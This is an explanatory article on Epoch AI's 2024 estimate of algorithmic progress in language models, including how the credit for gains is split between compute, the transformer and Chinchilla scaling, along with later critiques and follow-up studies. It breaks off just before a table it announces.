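# How Epoch's 2024 paper divided language model progress between compute, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling

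## What the paper measured and how its model works

A language model is a program that predicts text. In 2012 the best ones struggled to form coherent sentences, but by 2023 hundreds of millions of people were using models such as GPT-4. Over those years developers trained their models with far more computing power and found better training methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to work out how much of the improvement came from each in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, or at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Growth in computing power contributed more than better methods did.

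A language model takes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss, or cross-entropy per token, measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the test text. Most papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, which is about what a model would score if it always split its probability equally among 20 tokens that included the correct one.

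A model's parameters, N, are the adjustable values inside the network, and its training tokens, D, are the text it learns from. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, which is roughly 6 × N × D. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

"Algorithmic progress" here means any change over time that lowers the compute needed to reach a given loss, including better network designs and cleaner training text. Epoch looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out later enhancements such as prompting a model to reason step by step. It expressed progress in units of compute. An innovation that lets a model reach the same loss with half the compute has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Effective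 compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference year, so a lab can double it by training for twice as long or by finding methods that are twice as efficient.

### The data

Epoch's researchers collected more than 400 language models from around 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. The analysis needs each model's perplexity score, publication date, parameter count and training set size, which were all available for about 231 of these models. The scores are on three standard test collections. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 contain Wikipedia articles and share a test set, while Penn Treebank is an older and smaller collection of newspaper text. Data before 2017 are sparse.

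Some papers report many similar models (one on Meta's OPT family supplied 14), and treating these as independent evidence would make the results look more certain than they are. The main fit therefore uses at most three models per paper, which removes a few dozen more models. The researchers also left out models that look up documents while predicting, compressed models and models that learn from a larger "teacher" model, because they expected these kinds to scale differently.

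Perplexities from different papers aren't perfectly comparable. Switching from whole words to word pieces cut the perplexity of one older network by about 30%, and adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data lowered one 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Newer models also process longer stretches of text at once, and Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that this lowers loss each year by 10–60% of the amount they credit to algorithmic progress. They still think the overall trend is real, because they estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, which is more than they think year-to-year changes in how models are tested could produce.

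### From a scaling law to a doubling time

The starting point is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of a training run. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this one in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is never perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is that from having a finite amount of training text. The scaling exponents a and b determine how fast those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

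As it stands the formula has no place for better methods. Ho and colleagues added one by supposing that each year of progress makes a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. If t is the number of years since a reference year, then

N_eff = N · e^(g_N·t) and D_eff = D · e^(g_D·t)

where g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Putting these into the scaling law gives

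L = E + (A/N^a) · e^(−c_N·t) + (B/D^b) · e^(−c_D·t)

with c_N = a·g_N and c_D = b·g_D. The fit to the data yields a, b, c_N and c_D, and the growth rates follow by division: g_D = c_D/b, and likewise for parameters. Effective data then double every (b/c_D) · ln 2 years. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum g_N + g_D, and its doubling time is

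T = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

Progress that doubles effective compute in T years also halves, in T years, the physical compute needed for a fixed loss.

The published fit gives a = 0.083, b = 0.030, c_N = −0.001 and c_D = 0.038. So g_N is about −0.01 and g_D about 1.27, which means effective compute grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year and doubles in about 6.6 months. The published median doubling time is a little shorter because it comes from many refits on resampled data. Nearly all of the measured progress is in the use of data. Because b is so small, dividing by it turns a modest yearly fall in loss into a very large gain in compute.

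The formula uses the calendar year to represent everything that improved, including architectures, optimisers and data. It also assumes that all labs had equally good methods in a given year. Using time as the driver is itself open to question, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence that growth in compute may account for most of the measured gains.

Epoch also set E to zero in the main fit because E is hard to estimate from its data. As a check, it refitted the model with E included. The doubling time was 5.4 months, close to the main result, but the estimate of E for WikiText-103 was also about zero.

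### The estimates, and why they changed

Ho and colleagues tried around 90 variants of the formula, some with separate rates of progress for each test collection and some with different exponents for transformers (the architecture behind nearly all current language models). They compared the variants by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the formula to all the models but one, predicts the one left out, and repeats this for each model. The variant they preferred has separate constants A and B for each test collection and uses the same values for everything else. Another variant predicted slightly better, but it gives a different rate of progress for each collection, and they wanted a single rate. Variants with no progress over time had errors about a third larger, which is decent evidence that something besides size was improving.

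The preferred formula gives a median doubling time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the different formulas gives 7.5 months, the source of the headline figure of about eight months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The main text labels this second interval 95%, but the abstract's label of 90% must be right, because an appendix gives a wider 95% interval for the same estimate. The 1.7 to 22.5 month interval is equivalent to yearly progress of about 1.4-fold to more than a hundredfold, though the authors are sceptical of the fast end.

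Readers will also see older numbers from the paper's March 2024 preprint, which Epoch AI summarised as a doubling "every 5 to 14 months". The final version came out at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The table gives median doubling times in months, with 95% intervals, for both versions.

| Version | Preferred formula | Across formulas |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) |
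| NeurIPS 2024 | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

Between the March version and the final one, Epoch rechecked the data, corrected errors, and changed how it pooled the formulas. In March it had pooled the ten best combinations of formula and fitting penalty, so the same formula could appear several times with different penalties. For the final version it used each formula once, with its best penalty, so that the interval would better reflect disagreement between formulas. The central estimate across formulas barely changed, and the uncertainty around it grew.

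### Where the fit is weak

The biggest difficulty is that later models mostly have both better methods and more compute, so a formula that attributes slightly less of the improvement to size and slightly more to the date can fit the data nearly as well. "Algorithmic progress in language models" lists this among its limitations. Separating the two effects would require many models that are old and huge, or new and tiny, and few of those exist.

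The split between parameters and data is also uncertain. In the resampled fits, when the yearly coefficient for parameters is high, the one for data is low, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. Their sum is steadier and is positive in about 95% of the resamples. Anson Ho, one of the two lead authors, later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the gain from data efficiency to parameter efficiency, while the result for compute stayed much more stable. The finding that progress came almost entirely from better use of data therefore deserves little weight.

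The result for compute is also sensitive to such choices, even one as seemingly minor as how to count training data. The main fit uses the size of the training set, but a model can read the same text many times. When the authors counted every token a model saw, including repeats, the median doubling time fell to 3.0 months. When they also assumed a single pass wherever a paper gave no number, it fell to 1.7 months, with an interval wide enough to include no progress. Counting repeats at a discount, under the same assumption, brought it back to 5.8 months. They have good reason to distrust the undiscounted count, since models in some papers were trained for between 100 and 1,000 passes over their data, and the later passes teach a model very little.

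The fitted exponent b is 0.030 (0.040 in March), far below the value from controlled experiments. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the DeepMind training runs from a chart in Hoffmann's paper and refitted the scaling law to them. These runs all used the same methods, so only size varied. The refit gave a b of 0.366. (Hoffmann's team had reported 0.285, but their fitting program had stopped too early.) Ten times more data shrinks the data term by 57% with an exponent of 0.366, but by only 7% with 0.030.

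Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of compute in their data. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between roughly 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Within most of that range, Hoffmann's law and an earlier one by Jared Kaplan and colleagues have similar slopes, though Kaplan's has a much smaller exponent. The two laws differ clearly only below about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and above 10^22, where there are few models to distinguish them.

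The missing irreducible loss, E, probably matters too. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues puts E at about 1.82. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, their formula predicts a loss of about 2.53, of which the data term is only 0.36. A pure power law with no floor, drawn through the total loss at that point, would have a data exponent of about 0.05. "Algorithmic progress in language models" gives this explanation little weight because the exponents hardly moved when E was put back into the fit. But the fitted E was about zero on WikiText-103, which can't be right for real text, so the check mostly shows that the paper's data can't locate the floor. Leaving out the floor would at least be a fairly harmless error, because it shrinks b and c_D together and the doubling time depends on their ratio.

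### Whitfill's argument about selection

A less harmless explanation came in August 2025, in Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Some labs have better methods than others in any given year, but Epoch's model assumes they are all equally good. A lab also knows something about the quality of its own methods, from small experiments for instance, before it decides how large a language model to train. If that knowledge affects the decision, the fit will not correctly separate the effect of size from the effect of quality.

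To show this he simplifies the formula to its data term. Let ε be the amount by which a lab's methods are better or worse than the trend for that year. Taking logarithms, the true relation is

ln L = ln B − b·ln D − c·t − b·ε

but the fit leaves out the last term:

ln L = ln B − b·ln D − c·t

This is the omitted-variable problem from econometrics. If ε is unrelated to D, leaving it out only adds noise. But if labs with better methods also use more data, their low losses come partly from quality, while the fit attributes them entirely to data. The estimate of b is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, c/b, is too low. If labs with better methods use less data, the fit overstates progress. Whitfill proves that the bias in estimated progress has the opposite sign to the correlation between data and quality, under mild assumptions and provided that the correlation isn't too strongly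 negative.

He gives arguments for both a positive and a negative correlation. It could be positive because the firms with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, or negative because a lab that is already ahead thanks to its methods may see no need to pay for more data.

He then simulated how large the bias could be, using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fit returned 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the bias depends heavily on how much he let labs differ, and he warns against taking these figures too seriously.

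His only evidence for the direction of the actual bias is the mismatch in exponents. He compares the experimental 0.37 with the March estimate of 0.04 and tentatively concludes that the paper may overstate the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. That would lengthen the doubling time from 6.1 months to more than four years. He also credits the 0.37 to Hoffmann's team, but their own figure would give a factor of seven. Replacing 0.04 with the NeurIPS exponent of 0.030 would give twelve. He calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

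Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. By Whitfill's algebra, selection that lowers b also raises c, by the shortfall in b times the yearly growth rate of training data. With a shortfall of 0.33, training data would need to grow only about 12% a year to produce all of the measured c, leaving no algorithmic progress. Training sets grew much faster than that, so the full correction would mean that methods got worse over the decade. A mixture of selection, a missing floor and a narrow range of compute seems more likely, but nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

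Ho has accepted the criticism in principle. In the 2026 Epoch AI essay, he calls the assumption of equal quality across labs "clearly false" and says that Whitfill's point is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that progress of several times a year is plausible, partly because other methods give similar answers. One of these methods, from the 2024 paper itself, doesn't use the exponents. Ho and his coauthors picked a level of performance, found later models that matched it, and tracked how much compute those models used. That compute halved every 11.7 months for models that matched Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, and every 16.6 months for those that matched a later one, ALiBi. Each trend is based on only a handful of models, and both halving times are longer than the headline figure, but they are much shorter than four years.

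## How the paper divides credit between compute and algorithms

Comparing the contributions of better methods and more compute requires knowing how fast compute grew, as well as the eight-month halving time. Ho and colleagues made the comparison in two ways. They multiplied out both growth rates over nine years, and they also took pairs of models and divided the improvement predicted by their formula into a share for compute and a share for methods. Compute contributed more by both measures, but the margins differed.

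### Comparing growth rates

If better methods double effective compute every 7.5 months, they double it 14.4 times in the 108 months from 2014 to 2023, a factor of about 22,000. For physical compute, the paper relies on earlier work by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who found that training compute doubled roughly every six months. The paper puts the growth in physical compute since 2014 at about a million-fold. Together the two factors make effective compute grow about 22-billion-fold.

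Because the factors multiply, the natural way to split the total is to count the doublings each one contributed, which is equivalent to taking logarithms. On this basis, Ho and colleagues credit physical compute with slightly under two-thirds of the growth.

The paper's figures for physical compute are inconsistent, however. Doubling every six months for nine years gives only about 260,000-fold growth, and million-fold growth takes ten years. The chart illustrating the comparison gives a third figure, 1.7 × 10^7. The table compares each figure with the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms.

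| Growth in physical compute | Where it comes from | Doublings | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 × 10^7 | Label on the chart | 24 | 62% |
| 1 million | Text of the paper | 20 | 58% |
| 260,000 | Six-month doubling for nine years | 18 | 56% |

Only the chart's figure gives a share slightly under two-thirds. Compute has the larger share in every row, but the rate of algorithmic progress matters more here and is much less certain. If physical compute doubles every 6 months and better methods double effective compute every T months, compute's share is T/(T + 6) over any period. The share is 56% if T is 7.5 months, and 50% if T is 6.1 months, the preferred formula's median. At the ends of the paper's 90% interval, 1.7 and 22.5 months, it is 22% and 79%. So the growth rates alone don't show that compute contributed more.

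Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. They don't see a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, anywhere in their data, though they would hardly expect to, since early researchers didn't train models with enormous amounts of compute. They also warn that some methods help more at one scale than at another, in which case gains from different years can't simply be multiplied.

### Dividing the predicted improvement

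The second approach applies the fitted formula to two real models, such as a small one from 2012 and GPT-3. GPT-3 has more parameters, more training data and a later date, and the formula predicts how much these changes together lower perplexity. Because the formula is nonlinear, the benefit of each change depends on which others have already been made. The approach therefore uses a Shapley value, a tool from game theory, which averages what each change adds over every possible order of introducing them.

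The paper doesn't work through a case, but its published coefficients are enough to build one. For WikiText-103 they give

L = 2.47 · n^(−0.083) + 2.21 · d^(−0.030) · e^(−0.038·t)

where n and d are the growth in parameters and data from a small starting model, and t is the number of years since then. (This leaves out the near-zero progress in parameter efficiency.) Suppose that parameters grow 1,000-fold, data grow 1,000-fold and seven years pass. The loss falls from 4.67 to 2.76, and perplexity from 107 to 15.9.

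Better methods account for 26% of the total fall in perplexity, averaged over the six possible orders of adding better methods, more parameters and more data. If better methods come first, they lower perplexity from 107 to 64, which is 47% of the fall. If they come last, the larger model and dataset have already brought perplexity down to 24, and better methods lower it only to 15.9, which is 9% of the fall. Their share is 16% if they come after the parameters but before the data, and 27% if they come after the data but before the parameters.

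Counting doublings in the same example gives algorithms a larger share, 39%. Seven years of algorithmic progress multiply effective data, and so effective compute, by about 7,100, while physical compute grows a million-fold. The two answers differ because this method counts every doubling of effective compute equally, although doublings don't all lower the loss by the same amount. In the fitted formula, loss responds much more to parameters than to data, and all the algorithmic progress works through data. Multiplying effective data by 7,100 lowers the loss by 0.52 from the starting point, whereas multiplying parameters by only 1,000 lowers it by 1.08.

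These are some of the shares Ho and colleagues calculated for real pairs of models. The transformer replaced two older designs, the RNN (recurrent neural network) and the LSTM (long short-term memory network, an improved kind of RNN).

| From | To | More parameters | More data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| RNN, 2012 | GPT-2 | 47.7% | 20.1% | 32.9% |
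| RNN, 2012 | GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% |

In the paper's summary, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the gains to compute, meaning parameters and data together, and 5–40% to algorithms. That range fits the March preprint better than the final version. Algorithms' share ran from 4.9% to 40.8% in the preprint's table, but runs from 5.0% to 43.8% in the final one. Ho and colleagues say that the values are only illustrative, because they rest on point estimates that don't account for uncertainty, and that the values "weakly support" the view that compute mattered more.

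### What the shares depend on

The split depends heavily on which two models are compared. Algorithms get 32.9% of the credit for the improvement from the 2012 RNN to GPT-2, but only 5.0% for the improvement from the 2018 transformer to GPT-2. Ho and colleagues read the lower shares in later pairs as a sign that spending on compute had outpaced innovation. They don't think innovation slowed down, because when they let the rate of progress change at some cutoff year, it was usually slightly faster afterwards. The table couldn't show a slowdown in innovation, since its formula assumes a constant rate of progress.

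The shares also depend on how progress is measured. In the worked example, measuring the fall in loss instead of perplexity changes the average share for algorithms only from 26% to 24%, but it narrows the range across orders from 9–47% to 22–27%. The range is wider for perplexity because the same fall in loss reduces perplexity more when perplexity is high, so whatever comes first gets more credit. Counting doublings of effective compute changes the average much more, to 39%. The best measure depends on the question. Loss is probably better for explaining why models predict text better, while doublings are more useful for working out how much compute better methods saved.

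The formula used for these shares has no separate term for the transformer. It attributes 17.9% of the progress between the 2016 LSTM and the 2018 transformer to algorithms, which is what the average trend predicts for the time between them. The figure would be the same if the 2018 model had been another LSTM of the same size.

Some innovations are hard to credit because they make more compute usable. Suppose a new design doesn't help small models but allows training on ten times as many chips. Neither the design nor the extra chips would help without the other. A Shapley calculation that included this dependence would give each half the credit, which is a reasonable convention rather than an empirical finding. The formula in the 2024 paper doesn't include the dependence, so it counts all the extra parameters and data as scaling. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for the transformer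 may be too low for this reason.

Finally, the calculation divides the formula's prediction. It can't show how good models would be today if labs had kept their 2012 methods or budgets. If the formula mixes up the effects of size and quality, as Whitfill argues it might, the shares have the same error.

### The earlier study of image recognition

The method comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) by Erdil and Besiroglu, who later worked on the language paper. They studied models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, building on a dataset of 124 models. Their formula predicts accuracy from effective compute and effective data. They attributed 25–70% of the improvement between pairs of models to algorithms and 30–55% to compute, and concluded that the two had been about equally important.

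Much of the apparent difference between this result and the one for language comes from how the two papers count data. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth in data separately, while the language paper includes it in compute. For the progress from AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, to ViT-e, a very large 2022 model, they give algorithms 41.6% of the credit, compute 43.6% and data 14.8%. Scaling, meaning compute and data together, therefore gets more than half the credit, as it does in nine of their eleven pairs of models.

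They also repeated the analysis with accuracy converted to log-odds, and the share of algorithms moved by less than two percentage points in every pair. But the studies differ on the kind of algorithmic progress, which was nearly all better use of compute in vision and nearly all better use of data in language. This is another reason not to rely on the split within algorithmic progress, though the formulas aren't identical (the vision one has a term for compute where the language one has parameters).

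### How much of the progress is better data

Ho and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the algorithmic progress they measured came from better training text and how much came from better use of the same text. Several people now think better text accounts for the larger part. Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Epoch AI accepted in a 2026 essay that it might be true.

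The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two, using at most 10^19 FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the whole period, and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

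If the gains from better recipes and better data were independent, they should multiply to about 44-fold. But when Patel and Han changed both together, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. The gains therefore overlap substantially, at least when measured in compute, and the credit each gets again depends on which is counted first. Better recipes are worth 3.7-fold if they are counted first but only about 1.25-fold if they are counted after better data, and data get more of the credit in either order.

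The result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training data matters more, while large models can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Many changes to model design were meant for larger scales than the experiment reached, and Patel and Han think these changes helped mainly by making more compute usable. They also did little tuning of each recipe. The choice of benchmarks matters too. The Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with everyday multiple-choice questions.

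Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar view from published results, though he stresses that he isn't an expert on training language models. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling correction, improvements to the learning algorithm have probably cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, roughly 600 times less than the approximately $43,000 spent on GPT-2. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6-fold of the difference, better learning algorithms for 5-fold, better use of the hardware for 2.5-fold and better data for 8-fold.

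Byrnes also expects better data to raise benchmark scores but probably not to lower perplexity, which is what Ho and colleagues measured. New data can lower perplexity when it resembles the test, as it did for the model whose score improved once its training data included Wikipedia. But about 85% of the models in the 2024 dataset had trained on the test collection's own training text, so most already had closely matching material. A fit to those models alone gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, close to the main result. Better data therefore probably explains less of the paper's trend than of the progress on benchmarks since then.

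### Compute's share in newer models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute an even larger role. (Thompson also co-wrote the 2024 paper.) They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression predicts the log-odds of a model's score from the logarithm of its compute, its release period and its developer. The release period represents progress that all developers share, and the developer term represents a company's own "secret sauce". They attribute the remaining variation in scores to the individual models.

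They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They took the best model from the first and last periods of their data and calculated how much each term contributes to its score. Compute's share rises from 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, while shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5. If we count doublings and leave out the company and model effects, compute accounts for about 81% of the growth in effective compute, well above the 56–62% for 2014 to 2023.

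The higher share comes from the growth in compute, not from slower algorithmic progress. A 7.5-fold algorithmic gain between early 2023 and late 2024 is a doubling about every seven months, close to the 2024 paper's estimate. The figure for compute growth depends heavily on the choice of endpoints. Llama 2 appeared in July 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so 5,000-fold growth would mean that compute doubled every six or seven weeks. But Llama 2 was only the best model in the dataset for its period, and OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. If compute had kept doubling every six months, it would have grown about 9-fold between the two dates, and its share would be a little over half.

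The compute figures for GPT-4.5 and other large closed models are also outside estimates. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these models and still found that scaling was the main source of progress at the frontier. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models.

Their main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they added the ten in their data, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. After pre-training, developers train such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Jared Kaplan, of the 2020 scaling law and now chief science officer at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training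 loss doesn't depend on this later stage. Patel and Han think that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, so a division of credit for pre-training covers less of overall progress than it did in 2023.

The pre-training loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Under a scaling law, steady growth in effective compute makes loss fall ever more slowly, so effective compute must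 have grown much faster after early 2026 than before. We can't tell from the loss figures alone whether this came from larger training runs, better methods or training text that looks more like OpenAI's code.

The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that both compute and methods caused the acceleration. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pre-training, then solved the problem around March 2026. It applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the compute that had become available in the meantime. If that is right, the acceleration has the same problem as the data from 2012 to 2023, because compute and methods improved together.

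## What the transformer was worth in compute

The formula Epoch used to divide up the progress has no separate term for the transformer, so Ho and colleagues estimated its contribution with a modified version. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, so it must finish each step before starting the next. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to give each token direct access to all the earlier tokens in its context, and in training it processes all the positions in a passage at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it soon became dominant in language modelling.

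### Epoch's estimate

Epoch's dataset contains 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent networks such as LSTMs. Ho and colleagues kept their augmented scaling law but multiplied the predicted loss by a constant, s, for the transformers only:

L = s · (A/N_eff^a + B/D_eff^b)

The fitted value of s is about 0.946, so a transformer's loss is 5.4% lower than that of another model with the same parameters, data and date (90% interval 3.8% to 6.9%). Epoch then calculated how much compute would have to increase to close that gap. For a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the scale of the largest models at the time, the median compute-equivalent gain is a factor of 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). At 10^22 FLOP, it is 8.4.

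Epoch used logarithms to express the transformer's 9.6-fold gain as a share of all algorithmic progress. The total gain over nine years was about 22,000-fold, which Epoch rounded to 20,000, and ln 9.6 / ln 20,000 is 23%. Epoch calls the transformer's gain nearly two years of progress. A 9.6-fold gain is 3.3 doublings, which take about 24 months with a doubling time of 7.5 months and 20 months with the preferred formula's 6.1 months.

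In the March preprint, Ho and colleagues had estimated the gain at 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about 20% of algorithmic progress. The summary at the end of the NeurIPS version still gives a range of 3 to 46, which is the March interval rounded.

The fit pins down the difference in loss fairly well, but the conversion to compute makes it both large and uncertain. If a model has a loss of 3, a 5.4% reduction lowers its perplexity from 20 to 17. Suppose that loss falls with compute as C^(−x). To get the same reduction from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by (1/0.946)^(1/x):

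| Exponent x | Compute needed to lower loss by 5.4% |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.4 times |
| 0.05 | 3.0 times |
| 0.025 | 9.2 times |
| 0.02 | 16 times |

Epoch's factor of 9.6 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.025. At that exponent, the interval for the loss alone (3.8% to 6.9%) gives a compute factor between 4.7 and 17, and uncertainty about the exponent widens that range further. When Ho and colleagues added the same constant to their other formulas, most gave similar answers, but three gave much larger gains. They also tried to measure progress among the non-transformers alone, which left about half the data, and the interval for the doubling time (−11.7 to 8.0 months) was too wide to be useful.

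The constant also includes the effect of anything else that distinguishes the transformers in the dataset, such as the switch from whole words to word pieces, which many models made at about the time transformers arrived. That switch may matter less than it seems, because most models tested on the same collection used vocabularies of similar size.

Context length could push the estimate the other way. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the paper behind Kaplan scaling, compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same data with the same context length. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but predicted later ones less well. Tests on long passages therefore favour transformers more than tests on short ones, and Epoch didn't control for length.

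### The 61-fold figure

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an OpenAI study mainly about image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation system, on English-to-French with 61 times less training compute. Ho and colleagues cite this result as an example of a compute-equivalent gain. People sometimes mistake it for the 2024 paper's own estimate, which is much smaller.

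The factor of 61 is for translation, and it includes three years of other improvements as well as the change of architecture. *Attention Is All You Need* reported a better score than the best single English-to-French model of 2017 with less than a quarter of the training compute. That saving, a factor of a little over 4, is large but much smaller than 61.

### Training both designs

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are a better way to value a particular innovation. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first posted in November 2025 and since revised. (Neil Thompson is an author of both papers.) They wanted to know which innovations made up the 22,000-fold gain.

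The experiments began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time. Most changes improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Four improvements made since 2017 would have given a 3.55-fold gain if their separate effects multiplied, but together they gave only a 1.33-fold gain. Moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer cut the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 by a factor of 7.9. Published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total gain to about 76-fold and left a factor of 290 unexplained.

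Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the missing gains appear only at larger scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers, on the same web text. The "early" transformer in their comparison is a modern one with four later improvements removed. They then fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached at each level of compute:

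L = 1.9 + K · C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the irreducible loss and α is the scaling exponent for compute.

| Design | α | K |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Early transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the later improvements help by about the same factor at every scale. The LSTM has a clearly lower exponent, so it falls further behind as compute grows. The transformer's advantage rises from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. By extrapolation, it is about 77-fold at the compute typical of notable models in 2017.

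For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable models and well below the compute of the largest runs. They estimate that, at that scale, replacing an LSTM with an early transformer trained with Kaplan scaling was equivalent to a 352-fold increase in compute. Epoch's estimate at almost the same compute is 8.4-fold.

Multiplying the transformer's 352-fold gain by 3.7 for the move to Chinchilla scaling and by 2.6 for everything else gives a total of about 3,360-fold. The transformer accounts for 72% of that total on a logarithmic scale. They compare the total with Epoch's 22,000-fold and conclude that a gap of only 6.5-fold remains. This understates the gap, because their total covers 2012 to 2023 while Epoch's covers 2014 to 2023. Doubling every eight months for eleven years would give about 93,000-fold, which would make the gap 28-fold.

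### Why there is no single multiplier

The transformer is what Gundlach and colleagues call a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. This follows from the exponents. If a transformer is trained with compute C, the factor by which an LSTM would need more compute to match it is

(K_L/K_T)^(1/α_L) · C^(α_T/α_L − 1)

where L and T stand for the LSTM and the transformer. With equal exponents, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be one number at every scale. With 0.089 and 0.067 the power is 0.33, so the gain roughly doubles each time compute grows tenfold.

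The transformer's compute advantage also depends on which model we start from. Under the rounded fits, an early transformer trained optimally with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP reaches a loss of 2.71. An LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1,400 times as much, to match it. If we start instead from an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it reaches a loss of 3.21, which the transformer can match with about 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 230 times less. The first ratio is larger because it compares the models at a lower loss, where the transformer's advantage is greater.

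The table repeats the calculation at other scales. Only the first row is close to the range of the experiments.

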